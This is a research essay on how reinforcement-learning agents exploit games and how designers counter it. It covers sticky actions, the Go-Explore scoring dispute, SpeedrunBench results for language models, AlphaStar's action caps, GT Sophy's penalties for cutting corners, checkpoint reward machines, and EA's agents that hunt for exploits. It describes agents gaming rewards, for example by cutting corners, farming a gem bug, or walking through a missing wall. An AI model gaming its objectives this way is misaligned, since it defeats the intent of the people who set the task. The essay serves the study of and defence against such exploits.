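Before sticky actions, researchers usually made the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of a game. This makes a single memorised list of actions fail, because enemies and hazards will be in different places. But the wait has no effect in Freeway. Everything after the wait is also still deterministic, so an agent that could tell how long it had waited would need only 31 lists, one for each possible wait.

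Starting from random points in a person's game has the same weakness, because the agent keeps full control once play begins. Machado and colleagues mention a Q\*bert bug that an agent can exploit with a perfectly timed sequence of actions, and neither method would prevent this.

Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would disrupt the timing of memorised runs, but it would harm fair play more than sticky actions do. In Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. A random delay that the agent can't cancel carries the same risk. With sticky actions, the agent can choose to do nothing before it reaches the edge, and the unwanted move will probably stop in time.

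### Current practice

The 2017 scores are out of date, but researchers still use the 0.25 setting. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) uses it for training and testing on 57 games. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) combines it with random waits of up to 30 steps, but its agents hold each action for 16 frames, so the repeats probably have little effect. *VS-Bench* (2025) applies the same two measures to vision-language models playing Pong.

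Researchers have been slower to adopt some of the other recommendations. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most work with sticky actions still gives the agent only the joystick actions that matter in each game, which should make the task easier.

*AtariBench* (2026) turns sticky actions off to remove randomness from its tests of vision-language models. Each run lasts 30 seconds at ten actions a second, so a fixed list of 300 actions would always get the same score. This repeatability matters less for a model new to the game than for one that can practise.

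### The dispute over Go-Explore

The Brute shows that an agent can exploit a deterministic game, but a researcher might also do this on purpose and deal with randomness later. In November 2018, a team at Uber announced such a method, Go-Explore, in *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018). Reaching the next reward in Montezuma's Revenge may take hundreds of exact actions, so most learning algorithms had made little progress on the game.

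Go-Explore has two phases:

1. The program keeps an archive of places it has reached and the moves that led there. It picks one, returns by loading a saved copy of the game, and explores with random actions. It adds any new place to the archive, and replaces an old route if it finds one with a higher score, or a shorter one with the same score.
2. The program then trains a neural network to do as well as its best runs in a game with some randomness. Training starts near the end of a run and moves the starting point back as the network improves.

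Loading saved games let Go-Explore solve the first level 45 times faster than replaying the moves would have. With some knowledge of the game, such as the hero's position and the room number, its networks averaged 469,209 points, compared with the previous record of 11,347.

Irpan objected that the comparison was unfair. The agent that set the earlier record was run with sticky actions, while Go-Explore's networks were run with only random waits at the start. Lehman and colleagues replied that they hadn't known the standard was changing. They tested the same networks with sticky actions, then trained new networks to handle those actions. The table gives the average scores, including those for Pitfall, another game with rare rewards.

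| Randomness | Montezuma's Revenge, no game knowledge | Montezuma's Revenge, with game knowledge | Pitfall, with game knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random waits in training and testing | 35,410 | 469,209 | about 21,000 |
| Sticky actions in testing only | 19,540 | 72,543 | 4,655 |
| Sticky actions in second-phase training and testing | 33,836 | 281,264 | 20,527 |

The networks lost between 45 and 85 per cent of their scores when tested with sticky actions they hadn't trained on. Training with sticky actions recovered nearly all the loss in two cases and more than half in the third. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) later reported in *Go-Explore* average scores of 43,763, 666,474 and 59,494 with both kinds of randomness, all higher than the original scores. Most of what Go-Explore had found therefore didn't depend on exact timing.

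### Randomness in training or only in testing

These results answered the objection about testing, but the first phase of Go-Explore still took place in a deterministic game. Ecoffet and colleagues defend this by distinguishing two kinds of problem. If a developer has a simulator, only the finished agent has to cope with randomness, and it doesn't matter how the search began. An agent that must learn in the real world faces randomness from the start. They suggest separate benchmarks for the two kinds.

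Irpan doubts that a deterministic solution can always become a reliable one. He imagines an archery game with a tiny bullseye worth 100 points and a wide one worth 50. Without wind, the agent should aim for the tiny one. If wind cuts the chance of a hit to 10 per cent for the tiny bullseye and 90 per cent for the wide one, the average scores are 10 and 45, so the agent should switch targets. But if the agent always aimed for the tiny bullseye in the search phase, the second phase would train it to copy the wrong plan.

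Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness, which they call the busy-highway problem. In a deterministic game, the program can find a lucky route straight through the traffic. It keeps this route because it is shorter than the detour over a bridge, even though no agent could follow it reliably. Training on more of the runs from the search might help, as long as some cross the bridge. The researchers suspect that an agent facing randomness throughout would avoid the problem.

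It is unclear how often this happens in real games. *First return, then explore* reports results for 11 difficult Atari games, comparing the best runs of the search phase with the networks' scores under sticky actions. The networks did better in seven games, equally well in one and worse in three. The biggest drop was in Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. Some of the lost points may have depended on exact timing, or the network may have failed to learn the route.

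*First return, then explore* also describes a version of Go-Explore that uses a trained network to return to earlier places instead of loading saved games. This lets it handle randomness throughout training.

Toromanoff and colleagues require the same conditions in training and testing because they consider this closer to realistic tasks. *Playing Atari Space Invaders with Sparse Cosine Optimized Policy Evolution* (2025) instead trains agents in a deterministic game, then retests them with sticky actions to guard against memorisation.

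Adding randomness during training seems better for blocking exploits than adding it only during testing. It makes a precisely timed trick less rewarding while the agent is still deciding between routes. Randomness in testing can reveal that an agent depends on such a trick, but the developer then has to retrain the agent.

Training with random disturbances may lower an agent's score in the undisturbed game. In an earlier experiment that Machado and colleagues describe, Hausknecht and Stone compared two sets of agents across 61 Atari games. The agents trained with disturbances held up better under several kinds of noise but scored lower when the game was deterministic.

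### What repeatable trials are worth

Determinism also makes faster runs easier to find. An agent can change one input, replay everything else exactly, and know that any difference in the result came from the change. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on this kind of search in nine games, including Super Mario Bros., Pokémon and the strategy game Civilization.

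The benchmark SpeedrunBench has two main ways to play. In online play, a model looks at the current screen and chooses the next action or a short series of actions. In trace editing, the model submits a complete list of inputs each turn, the game runs it, and the model finds out whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames. The model normally has 200 turns and may start with a working list or with nothing.

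In SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros., DeepSeek-V4-Pro started from a list that took 9,498 frames. With one trial per turn, it reduced this only to 9,428 after 200 turns. When it could try up to 200 lists before each submission, it reached 1,847 frames, within 7 per cent of the human record.

The same model also found a fast run, of 1,918 frames, without the extra trials, when it started with nothing and had one trial per turn. The slow starting list seems to have kept it from finding faster runs, and the extra trials helped it find them.

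With extra trials, GLM 5.2 went from 5,643 frames to 2,314 in Super Mario Land, within 3 per cent of the record. This needed about 220,000 trials over 114 hours, more than five times the maximum of 40,000 in the SuperTux test.

The models did much worse in longer games. The best online run to the first badge in Pokémon, by Claude Opus 5, took 160,021 frames, against a human record of about 40,435. No model improved that run by more than 1 per cent when editing it. In the racing game SuperTuxKart, the models started with a lap of 168 seconds and finished with laps of 165 to 168, more than two and a half times the record. None of these models had the extra trials, so some of the gap may come from the smaller budget.

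A good starting list also leaves little room for improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol saved three frames on an 18,834-frame tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. from 2003.

SpeedrunBench measures how fast the models get and doesn't test any defence against exploits. It treats every game as deterministic. Sticky actions would presumably make the search harder, because a model couldn't tell from one trial whether an edit had helped or the run had been lucky. They would also make a fixed list of inputs unreliable. With 50 input changes, the chance that every change took effect on time would be about one in 1.8 million, although the run could survive some delays.

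### Shortcuts that survive random repeats

Sticky actions make exact timing unreliable, whatever the agent is using it for. A difficult but fair series of 20 jumps, each of which works on only one frame, has the same 0.3 per cent chance of success as a glitch that needs the same timing. Ecoffet and colleagues defend sticky actions by arguing that people also press buttons slightly late or hold them too long, and that Atari games were designed for people. That is a good reason to expect the games to remain playable, but sticky actions can still prevent fair moves that only a machine could make.

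Sticky actions don't block shortcuts that need no precise timing. If a designer forgets to lock a door, an agent can still walk through it. The rabbit trick in Super Mario 64 seems to depend more on where Mario stands than on which frame the player presses a button, so sticky actions probably wouldn't block it either.

*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) gives another example from Celeste, where spikes kill the player only if the player is moving towards them. In a trick called the spike jump, the player passes up through the spikes, lands on the floor and jumps off again. The researchers' program rediscovered the trick after a short series of attempts with random inputs, even though it could add an input only on every fifth frame, so the trick probably doesn't need perfect timing. Banning it would be difficult, because an agent could perform it with different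 timing or mix in useless button presses.

Sticky actions don't fix bugs in the games either. Go-Explore found a little-known bug in Montezuma's Revenge called the "treasure room curse". After a particular sequence of actions, the hero can stay indefinitely in a room where gems worth 1,000 points each keep appearing, instead of moving to the next level. In 51 of the 57 runs that solved the first level without game knowledge, the best score came from this bug. Ecoffet and colleagues filtered out routes that triggered it, then trained their networks on the highest-scoring remaining route from each run. Sticky actions might make the bug harder to trigger, but the agent would need to trigger it only once to keep collecting gems.

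Toromanoff and colleagues found other faults when they removed the time limit on episodes. An emulator bug could freeze BattleZone and, less often, Yar's Revenge. More than 20 hours of random actions then neither earned a reward nor ended the episode. Another fault could make a score suddenly turn negative. The researchers found the freezes by chance and think other games may have them.

They deal with the freezes by ending an episode after five minutes without a reward. This wouldn't stop an agent in the treasure room, because each gem it collects resets the clock.

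*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends using environments that people developed independently of RL, partly to avoid reward hacking. Atari games meet this condition, which keeps researchers from choosing rewards that suit their own algorithms. But an independently developed game can still contain an exploit, as the treasure room shows.

Changing the game itself can reveal weaknesses that random repeats miss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of the Atari games they had trained on. The agents' performance dropped sharply, which the researchers attribute to a consistent reliance on shortcuts. These shortcuts are patterns that happened to work in the original game, and they don't have to involve glitches or fast finishes.

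For speedrunning contests between AI programs, Cook and colleagues suggest adding small disturbances that would ruin a pre-written script without changing the nature of the game. They also suggest holding the final on a version with levels the programs haven't seen. New levels would defeat a memorised route, but the spike jump would still work wherever there were suitable spikes.

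## StarCraft II and Gran Turismo: limits on reaction speed and penalties for cutting corners

Random action repeats make an agent's timing unreliable. Developers can also limit an agent more directly by capping how many actions it takes or delaying its reactions. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, capped the actions of AlphaStar, an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. Sony AI tested reaction delays on Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an agent that races cars, but relied on penalties to stop it cutting corners. AlphaStar's final version dates from 2019 and GT Sophy's main races from 2021. Neither team set out to block speedrun exploits, but AlphaStar shows what an agent can lose when its speed is limited, and GT Sophy's corner cutting is a shortcut that doesn't depend on quick reactions.

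### The complaint about AlphaStar

StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command large armies in real time. A player with the smaller army can win a battle by controlling each unit better, so speed matters. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM).

In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. TLO played a race (one of the game's three factions) that he doesn't use professionally. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when MaNa beat a newer version in a live game. Many viewers complained that AlphaStar had won the earlier games by controlling its units faster and more precisely than any person could, although DeepMind had described its speed as similar to a human's.

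*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) in its second game against MaNa, who averaged 270. MaNa was also faster over each player's fastest five seconds, at 615 APM against 495. These figures seemed to support DeepMind, but MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either any orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, and most of its actions there were precise orders to its units.

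An average can hide a burst like this. An agent that acts at 500 APM for five seconds and 150 APM for the other 55 seconds of a minute averages about 180 APM.

Korzekwa therefore looked at combat separately, in AlphaStar's five games against MaNa and in 15 games between professionals. All the rates in the table are five-second averages.

| Measure | APM |
|---|---|
| Professionals' usual peaks outside combat | 550–600 |
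| Professionals' usual peaks in combat | 200–350 |
| Fastest human combat he was confident about | 400–450 |
| Lowest combat peak of a professional who won | 215 |
| Lowest combat peak in an AlphaStar win over MaNa | just under 500 |

AlphaStar also kept up more than 500 APM in combat for over five seconds on six occasions, with no wasted clicks. Korzekwa concludes that its speed advantage was large enough to have influenced the match substantially. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and says he isn't an expert on the game. In those ten games, AlphaStar also had the advantage of seeing every visible part of the map at once, while its opponents had to move a camera.

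But speed alone doesn't explain the wins. Earlier StarCraft programs could perform tens of thousands of actions a minute and still hadn't beaten a professional.

### The tighter limits of 2019

DeepMind (2019) responded with a camera view and stronger limits on the frequency of AlphaStar's actions, which it worked out with TLO. The details are in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019):

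- A monitoring program between the agent and the game lets through at most 22 non-duplicate actions in each five-second window. At a steady pace this is 264 a minute.
- About 110 milliseconds pass between a frame appearing and the game carrying out AlphaStar's response to it.
- AlphaStar decides in advance when it will next look at the game. The gap averages about 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds.
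- It sees full details only of the area in its camera view, and moving the camera is one of its actions.

Only the cap and the camera are deliberate handicaps. The 110-millisecond delay comes from the network connection and computation time, and it applied in live games but not in training. This delay and the gaps between observations make AlphaStar fairly slow to react to unexpected events. If an event happens at a random moment in a 370-millisecond gap, the next observation comes 185 milliseconds later on average, so the response comes after about 295 milliseconds. Uneven gaps would make the average longer.

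Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public matchmaking system against people who had opted into the experiment. It earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. These put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8 per cent of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* points out that AlphaStar still couldn't beat the very best players. TLO's rating was 6,336. Anonymity helped AlphaStar, because nobody could play it repeatedly to look for weaknesses. MaNa had won the live game in January by finding a flaw in how AlphaStar managed its units.

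Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents under different caps in a simplified setting with one map and one pairing of races. The agent reached an internal rating of 1,540 with the normal cap, 1,145 with a tenth of that cap, and about 1,400 with no cap. The researchers suggest that an agent without a cap may spend its training refining small combat tricks instead of learning varied strategies.

### Do the new limits still allow bursts?

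The cap of 22 actions per five seconds doesn't limit the pace within those five seconds. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so an agent could take all 22 actions in one second, a rate of more than 1,300 a minute, if its computer kept up. The cap also ignores duplicate actions, which helps explain why the game recorded AlphaStar at much more than 264 APM. The table compares AlphaStar with its human opponents. The middle figure in each cell is the 99.9th percentile, a rate that only one measurement in a thousand exceeded.

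| Race | AlphaStar: average, 99.9th percentile, maximum | Humans: average, 99.9th percentile, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200, 554, 755 | 260, 789, 890 |
| Protoss | 205, 537, 621 | 234, 907, 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259, 823, 1,192 | 317, 1,663, 4,199 |

AlphaStar was slower on every measure, but this comparison has the same weakness as the January one. A Zerg player can hold down a key to repeat an order many times a second, so the human maximum of 4,199 is a poor measure of speed in battle. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that human and computer actions are hard to compare, because a computer can carry out a different, exact action at every step. They also report the game's count of "effective" actions, but neither count separates combat from the rest of play.

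The other evidence suggests that the worst bursts were gone. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who thought they had played against AlphaStar online, and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none of them in combat. He hadn't analysed these games as carefully as the earlier ones. TLO wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but didn't feel superhuman. He wasn't an independent judge, since he had helped set the limits and co-written the paper.

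A former semi-professional player, commenting on LessWrong's copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, calls the debate about APM misguided. The player argues that being good at StarCraft means working out the right actions very fast, so a program that does this faster is simply better. This definition of skill is reasonable, but it leaves out what the game's designers intended. Vinyals and colleagues argue that the designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game.

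AlphaStar had no incentive to finish quickly, because it received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discount for time. The cap limited only how fast it could act. It wouldn't have stopped the StarCraft II agents that farmed enemy shields for reward, since they could do that at any speed.

### How GT Sophy's reward discouraged corner cutting

A racing agent has a reason to hurry, and driving across the grass may be the fastest way round a bend. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, an agent trained on three tracks in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation 4 game. Ten times a second, the agent chooses how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. It has a map of the track and sees roughly the next six seconds of road. A team of four GT Sophy cars lost to four leading human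 drivers by 86 points to 70 in July 2021, then won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

The main part of the reward is progress along the track:

progress reward = *l*′ − *l*

Here *l* is the distance in metres from the start to the point on the centre line nearest to the car, and *l*′ is the same distance one step later. This measure unintentionally rewards cutting corners. Suppose the centre line through a chicane (a short series of turns that forces cars to slow down) is 200 metres long, but a car can drive 120 metres straight across the grass instead. The nearest point on the centre line still advances by 200 metres, so the car is credited with the full distance in less time.

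Wurman and colleagues closed this loophole in two ways. The car earns no progress while it is off course, and it also gets a penalty:

off-course penalty = −(*t*′ − *t*) × *v*²

In this formula, *t* is the total time the car has spent off course, *t*′ is that total one step later, and *v* is the car's speed in kilometres per hour. The researchers multiply the penalty by a weight they chose for each track. The penalty for touching a wall has the same form.

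Without the penalty, withholding progress might not be enough, because the same shortcut can increase the total reward on a faster track. Suppose a car that stays on the track takes 5 seconds to drive through the chicane and earns 200 metres of progress. A second car cuts across the grass in 2 seconds and earns nothing, but then has 3 seconds to drive down the next straight. At 180 km/h it covers 150 metres in that time, 50 fewer than the first car. At 300 km/h it covers 250 metres, 50 more than the first car. GT Sophy's discount factor of 0.9896 reduces the value of a reward by about 10 per cent for each second of delay, which shrinks this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

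The game counts a car as off course when at least three of its tyres are out of bounds. The researchers needed the game's check because the legal area doesn't match the edges on the agent's map, and often includes kerbs and other tarmac. Most games have no such record of where the player is supposed to go.

### Changing the penalty for one track

Wurman and colleagues changed the penalty for the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, where their car could exceed 300 km/h and the corners were particularly easy to cut. At such speeds the squared formula would have produced enormous penalties, which can make training unstable, so they replaced *v*² with *v*. They also doubled the penalty in the difficult first and last chicanes.

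A car crossing a fixed stretch of grass spends less time on it if it drives faster. The total penalty still rises with speed under the squared formula, but speed cancels out in the new formula, so the agent receives the same penalty per metre however fast it drives. The table shows the penalty for crossing 120 metres of grass at a steady speed, before weighting.

| Speed | Time off course | Penalty with *v*² | Penalty with *v* |
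|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 4.32 seconds | 43,200 | 432 |
| 200 km/h | 2.16 seconds | 86,400 | 432 |
| 300 km/h | 1.44 seconds | 129,600 | 432 |

A fixed penalty per metre can be too low at a corner where cutting saves a lot of time. This may be why the two chicanes needed double the penalty.

The reward for overtaking created another incentive to cut corners. GT Sophy gained reward for getting ahead of nearby cars and lost the same amount for falling back, so it couldn't accumulate reward by repeatedly passing and dropping behind. But a car could still overtake by driving straight across a chicane, so Wurman and colleagues switched off the overtaking reward in those two chicanes.

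Even then, GT Sophy sometimes left the course. In the October race at Sarthe, it and the human drivers received several small penalties for doing so, mostly in the final chicane, though these may have been driving errors rather than deliberate shortcuts. As another safeguard, the researchers saved thousands of versions of the agent during training and considered lap times, collisions and time off course when choosing which ones to race.

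On a second track, Lago Maggiore, removing the off-course penalty reduced the share of laps that stayed within bounds from 98 to 90 per cent and raised the average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds. Leaving the road doesn't seem to have saved time there, so the penalty probably helped mainly by teaching the agent to drive properly.

The researchers also tried to encourage speed by giving agents a fixed penalty for every step. These agents took more than 130 seconds a lap. In an earlier draft, quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File*, the researchers wrote that an agent trained this way never learned to complete the track. Unlike the progress reward, which gives credit for every metre in the right direction, a fixed penalty doesn't help an untrained agent learn which way to go.

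Penalties can also discourage fair driving. When the researchers simply raised the penalty for collisions at Sarthe, the agent became very timid. A large enough off-course penalty might similarly keep an agent away from the edge of the road, where the fastest legal line often runs.

### Racing with slower reactions

GT Sophy normally reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while a commonly quoted figure for professional athletes is 200 to 250. A referee of Wurman and colleagues' paper asked how GT Sophy would perform with a 250-millisecond delay. The researchers retrained it to drive alone on Lago Maggiore with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and report that all three versions achieved a "superhuman lap time".

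The paper doesn't give the individual lap times, so it is unclear exactly how much the delay slowed GT Sophy. The effect was probably small, because GT Sophy had its narrowest lead on this track. In the July time trial, GT Sophy completed its lap in 114.249 seconds and Valerio Gallo, a champion Gran Turismo player, completed his in 114.466. Gallo later improved to 114.181 after seeing the line GT Sophy took.

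The result makes sense because the track doesn't change. At 200 km/h a car travels about 14 metres in 250 milliseconds, and an agent that knows the road ahead can learn to decide 14 metres earlier. The researchers also varied how often the agent could act, from 5 to 60 times a second, and found no substantial benefit above 10 times a second. In their reply to the referees, they wrote that "driving is not a twitch game". A delay might matter more in traffic, where other cars can brake without warning, but they tested it only on an empty track.

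They also didn't test whether a delay made GT Sophy cut fewer corners. It probably wouldn't, because driving across the grass takes planning rather than fast reactions, and an agent that can anticipate a braking point can also anticipate where to leave the road.

### When slowing works

AlphaStar's disputed advantage came from giving many exact orders in a few seconds, so a cap on its actions could reduce that advantage. Cutting a corner saves time because the route is shorter, so slowing the driver down doesn't remove the benefit. If a chicane takes 5 seconds to drive through properly and 2 seconds to cut, making both take 20 per cent longer increases the time saved from 3 seconds to 3.6. Cutting remains worthwhile until the designer penalises the route or refuses to count it.

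Slowing can still deter a shortcut if it applies only to the driver who took it. Gran Turismo forces a penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. On a straight where other cars drive at 300 km/h, the penalised driver loses two-thirds of a second for each second at 100 km/h, ignoring the time needed to brake and speed up again. The penalty would have to last 4.5 seconds to cancel the 3 seconds gained in the chicane. The game must first detect the offence, which requires the same knowledge of the intended route as GT Sophy's reward.

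Research from 2025 and 2026 also suggests that speed limits can leave a shortcut open. In 2025, a program rediscovered Celeste's spike jump despite a limit on how often it could press a button. In the trace-editing mode of SpeedrunBench, from 2026, a reaction delay would have no effect because the model edits a list of inputs and doesn't react to the game. A cap on the number of inputs could rule out some of these lists, but not one that reaches the goal by a shorter route with few button presses.

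### Paying only for checkpoints in order

A penalty has to be large enough to deter cutting at every corner, as the changes at Sarthe show. Ordered checkpoints avoid this problem by making the shortcut worthless. The designer places them along the intended route, and the agent earns reward only for reaching them in the right order.

RL researchers can describe such a rule with a reward machine, which is a small automaton that runs alongside the game. It has a list of states, a starting state, and a rule for how each event changes the state and what reward the agent gets. Suppose a track has checkpoints A and B and a finish line C:

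| Current state | Event that earns 1 point | New state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The car reaches A | Passed A |
| Passed A | The car reaches B | Passed B |
| Passed B | The car reaches C | Finished |

Any other event earns nothing and leaves the state unchanged. The agent also needs the current state as an input, because the screen alone doesn't show whether crossing the finish line will earn a point.

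The next table applies this machine to the earlier example, with an intended route of 500 steps, a glitch that reaches the finish in 100 and a discount factor of 0.99. The episode ends when the car reaches C.

| Route | Steps at which the car reaches each checkpoint | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Intended route | A at 150, B at 300, C at 500 | 0.277 |
| Glitch straight to the finish | C at 100 | 0 |
| Glitch between A and B | A at 150, B at 170, C at 370 | 0.427 |
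| Fair side road that misses B | A at 150, C at 450 | 0.221 |

Checkpoints make the glitch to the finish worth nothing, when it would otherwise be worth far more than the intended route. They also give the agent a much stronger learning signal on the intended route, because it earns its first point at step 150. Each checkpoint awards points only once, so the agent can't keep earning them by circling one checkpoint, as the boat in CoastRunners did with its targets.

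The glitch between A and B still works, because the car passes every checkpoint in order. A designer can add checkpoints to narrow the gaps, or combine them with a penalty for leaving the road. The machine also depends on the game detecting events reliably. If the game registers a checkpoint whenever a car is anywhere above it, a car that flies over the track can collect every checkpoint.

Reward machines could withhold reward for some glitches without detecting the glitches themselves. In Super Mario 64, for example, the machine could require Mario to open the 30-star door before anything beyond it earned reward. A player who used the rabbit to slip through without opening the door would earn nothing on the other side. The glitch would still be possible, because the machine doesn't block any action.

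The last row of the table shows a false positive. The designers built the side road as a fair alternative, and it is 50 steps faster than the main road. But it misses checkpoint B, so the machine doesn't count the finish. The agent earns 0.221 on the side road and 0.277 on the main road, so it learns to avoid the better route. If the reward were a single point for finishing, with no checkpoints, the agent would have preferred the side road to the main road.

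To fix this, the designer can put another checkpoint on the side road and let the machine accept either checkpoint after A. If the car reaches the new checkpoint at step 290, the side road is worth 0.287 and the agent has the right incentive again. But the designer first has to know about the side road and every other fair route.

Tasks with no fixed order need a machine with more states. If a player must visit three places in a set order, four states are enough. If any order is allowed, the machine has to track which places the player has visited, which takes eight states. Ten places take 11 states in a set order and 1,024 in any order.

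Designers may sometimes not know whether a route is fair. Checkpoints along the mountain path in Super Mario 64 would disqualify a player who finishes Koopa the Quick's race in zero seconds, but also one who talks to Koopa normally and then flies to the top using a cap and a cannon that the designers put in the game.

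## NHL 26: finding exploits with test agents and patching them

Checkpoints and penalties work only if the designer knows the intended route and the ways around it. Game studios often don't know all the ways around it, so they wait to see which shortcuts people find, fix some of them and look again. Speedrunners do much of the searching, but Electronic Arts (EA) has also trained RL agents to look for exploits in its ice hockey game EA Sports NHL 26.

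### How studios respond to speedrunners

The simplest response is to patch the glitch, as Nintendo seems to have done with its Switch 2 remake of Ocarina of Time. GamesRadar+'s *Zelda* reports that within days of the game's release, players found that the hero could keep jumping in mid-air and reach areas closed to him as a child. The player starts a jumping attack, opens the item menu, switches to another item, closes the menu for an instant and switches back. The hero then jumps again in mid-air. An update seems to have removed this trick and another that used treasure chests for huge leaps, according to Head Topics' *ゼルダの伝説 トオイのオカリナ リメイク版のアップデートでRTA用バグ修正*, which summarises a report by the Japanese site AUTOMATON. Nintendo's notes on the update mentioned neither trick.

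At the speedrunning event Awesome Games Done Quick 2025, a player used a glitch in one of Alan Wake 2's expansions to operate a lift from outside the lift. 80 Level's *Remedy Won't Fix a Bug in Alan Wake 2 Used by Speedrunners* reports that the developers at Remedy, the game's studio, hadn't known this was possible and immediately decided not to fix it. Ordinary players were unlikely to come across the glitch.

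The makers of Shovel Knight consulted speedrunners before release. *6 ways to make your game more appealing to speedrunners* (Francis, 2016) describes how these testers found rooms where the timing of the moving platforms left no perfect way through. They also quit to the main menu and reloaded whenever an enemy appeared at random on the map, because that was quicker than fighting it. The team removed the reason to reload, without forbidding it, by making these enemies stop appearing once a player is going fast enough.

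All four developers Francis interviewed said they would fix a bug only if it interfered with ordinary play. In Ratchet & Clank: Rift Apart, a glitch called the swingboost gives the player enormous forward speed. Speedrunners used it to finish the game in under two hours, but other players triggered it by accident and died. Kotaku Australia reports that Insomniac Games compromised by making the inputs more complicated, so that only players who wanted the swingboost would get it.

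That compromise wouldn't help much in RL training, since an agent that found the swingboost by chance would keep using it as long as it increased its reward. But a developer can force an agent to play the patched version, while people can refuse an update. VICE mentions instructions that help Hollow Knight speedrunners go back to older copies of the game, which still have the exploits its developers removed.

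### An agent that walked through a wall

RL agents' tendency to find shortcuts is useful to game testers. *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues, 2021) describes a small test map in which one wall lacked a collision mesh, the invisible shape that makes an object solid. The agent had ordinary gamepad controls. It received a reward for moving towards a goal and an equal penalty for moving away, so a detour round the wall took extra time and earned no extra reward.

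For comparison, the researchers used a scripted agent of the kind studios already had. It followed a navigation mesh, which is a map of the ground where characters are supposed to walk, so it kept to the intended paths and never tried to go through the wall. The RL agents spread out evenly over the map early in training, and by the end they walked straight through the wall to reach their goals.

Bergdahl and colleagues argue that a tester benefits from not knowing how a game is meant to be played. The way the agent sensed its surroundings may also have helped. It cast 12 rays in different directions, and such rays usually detect collision meshes, so it may have perceived an open gap where a person would have seen a wall.

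On a similar map with five places where a player could get stuck, the researchers marked each agent's position when its time ran out. The marks revealed all five places.

The researchers had planted these faults in small maps, so the experiment doesn't show how many faults an agent would find in a finished game. The maps also ran fast enough for the computers to carry out about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equate to 3,000 people playing at once. They needed that speed because training took between 50 million and a billion frames.

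### Scoring against the computer's goalkeeper

A full commercial game runs more slowly, and its faults are less obvious than a missing wall. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) worked with a development version of NHL 26 in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*. EA's human testers look for weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper that let players score too easily. The testers have to look again whenever the developers change the goalkeeper or another part of the game.

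The researchers trained an agent to search for exploits. It controls a single attacker, who starts near the centre line with only the goalkeeper to beat. It can skate, move the stick and use five buttons for feints. It receives the positions and movements of the puck, net and goalkeeper, along with its own last eight actions. It earns a reward for each goal and smaller rewards for bringing the puck closer to the net and for taking shots that the game's formula rates as promising.

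The agent acts only once every five frames, and the software smooths its stick movements. This throttling is meant to ensure that a person could perform any exploit the agent finds, but it doesn't protect the goalkeeper from those exploits.

Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents separately, each from a different random starting point. Training took between 16 and 152 minutes per agent. Nine agents ended up scoring with a snapshot from the left of the goal, and the other eleven with a backhand from the right.

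Standard training gives this result because it optimises for the best way to score rather than finding every good way. Suppose one shot beats the goalkeeper 90 per cent of the time, a second 88 per cent and a third 70 per cent. Some agents may settle on the second shot, but training steers them away from the third, even though a goalkeeper that concedes it so often probably has a fault. To find the third shot, the developers would have to fix the first two and train again or, if the first two were legitimate, change the reward so that the agent ignored them.

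### How RAID pushes the search elsewhere

The researchers' method, Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery (RAID), changes the reward automatically:

1. Train an agent in the usual way until it reaches a 90 per cent chance of scoring or stops improving.
2. Let the best version of the agent play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of its shots and its most common type of shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scores less than 10 per cent of the time.
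4. Train a new agent from scratch. It gets no reward for strategies that resemble anything on the list. Then repeat from step 2.

Two strategies count as similar if they use the same type of shot from positions no more than two metres apart. In symbols, a strategy *z* is new if, for every strategy *z*′ on the list,

type(*z*) ≠ type(*z*′) or distance(*z*, *z*′) > 2 m

If the list contains a backhand from a certain spot, another backhand from 1.5 metres away earns no reward, but one from 2.5 metres away earns the full reward. A wrist shot from the listed spot also earns the full reward.

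The two-metre figure came from the game developers' feedback. Fuchs and colleagues chose a hockey-specific rule so that testers could adjust it without understanding RL. A tester who gets too many near-duplicates can widen the circle to four metres. Testers can also add strategies to the list before the search starts, such as shots the designers want to work or known exploits the studio hasn't fixed.

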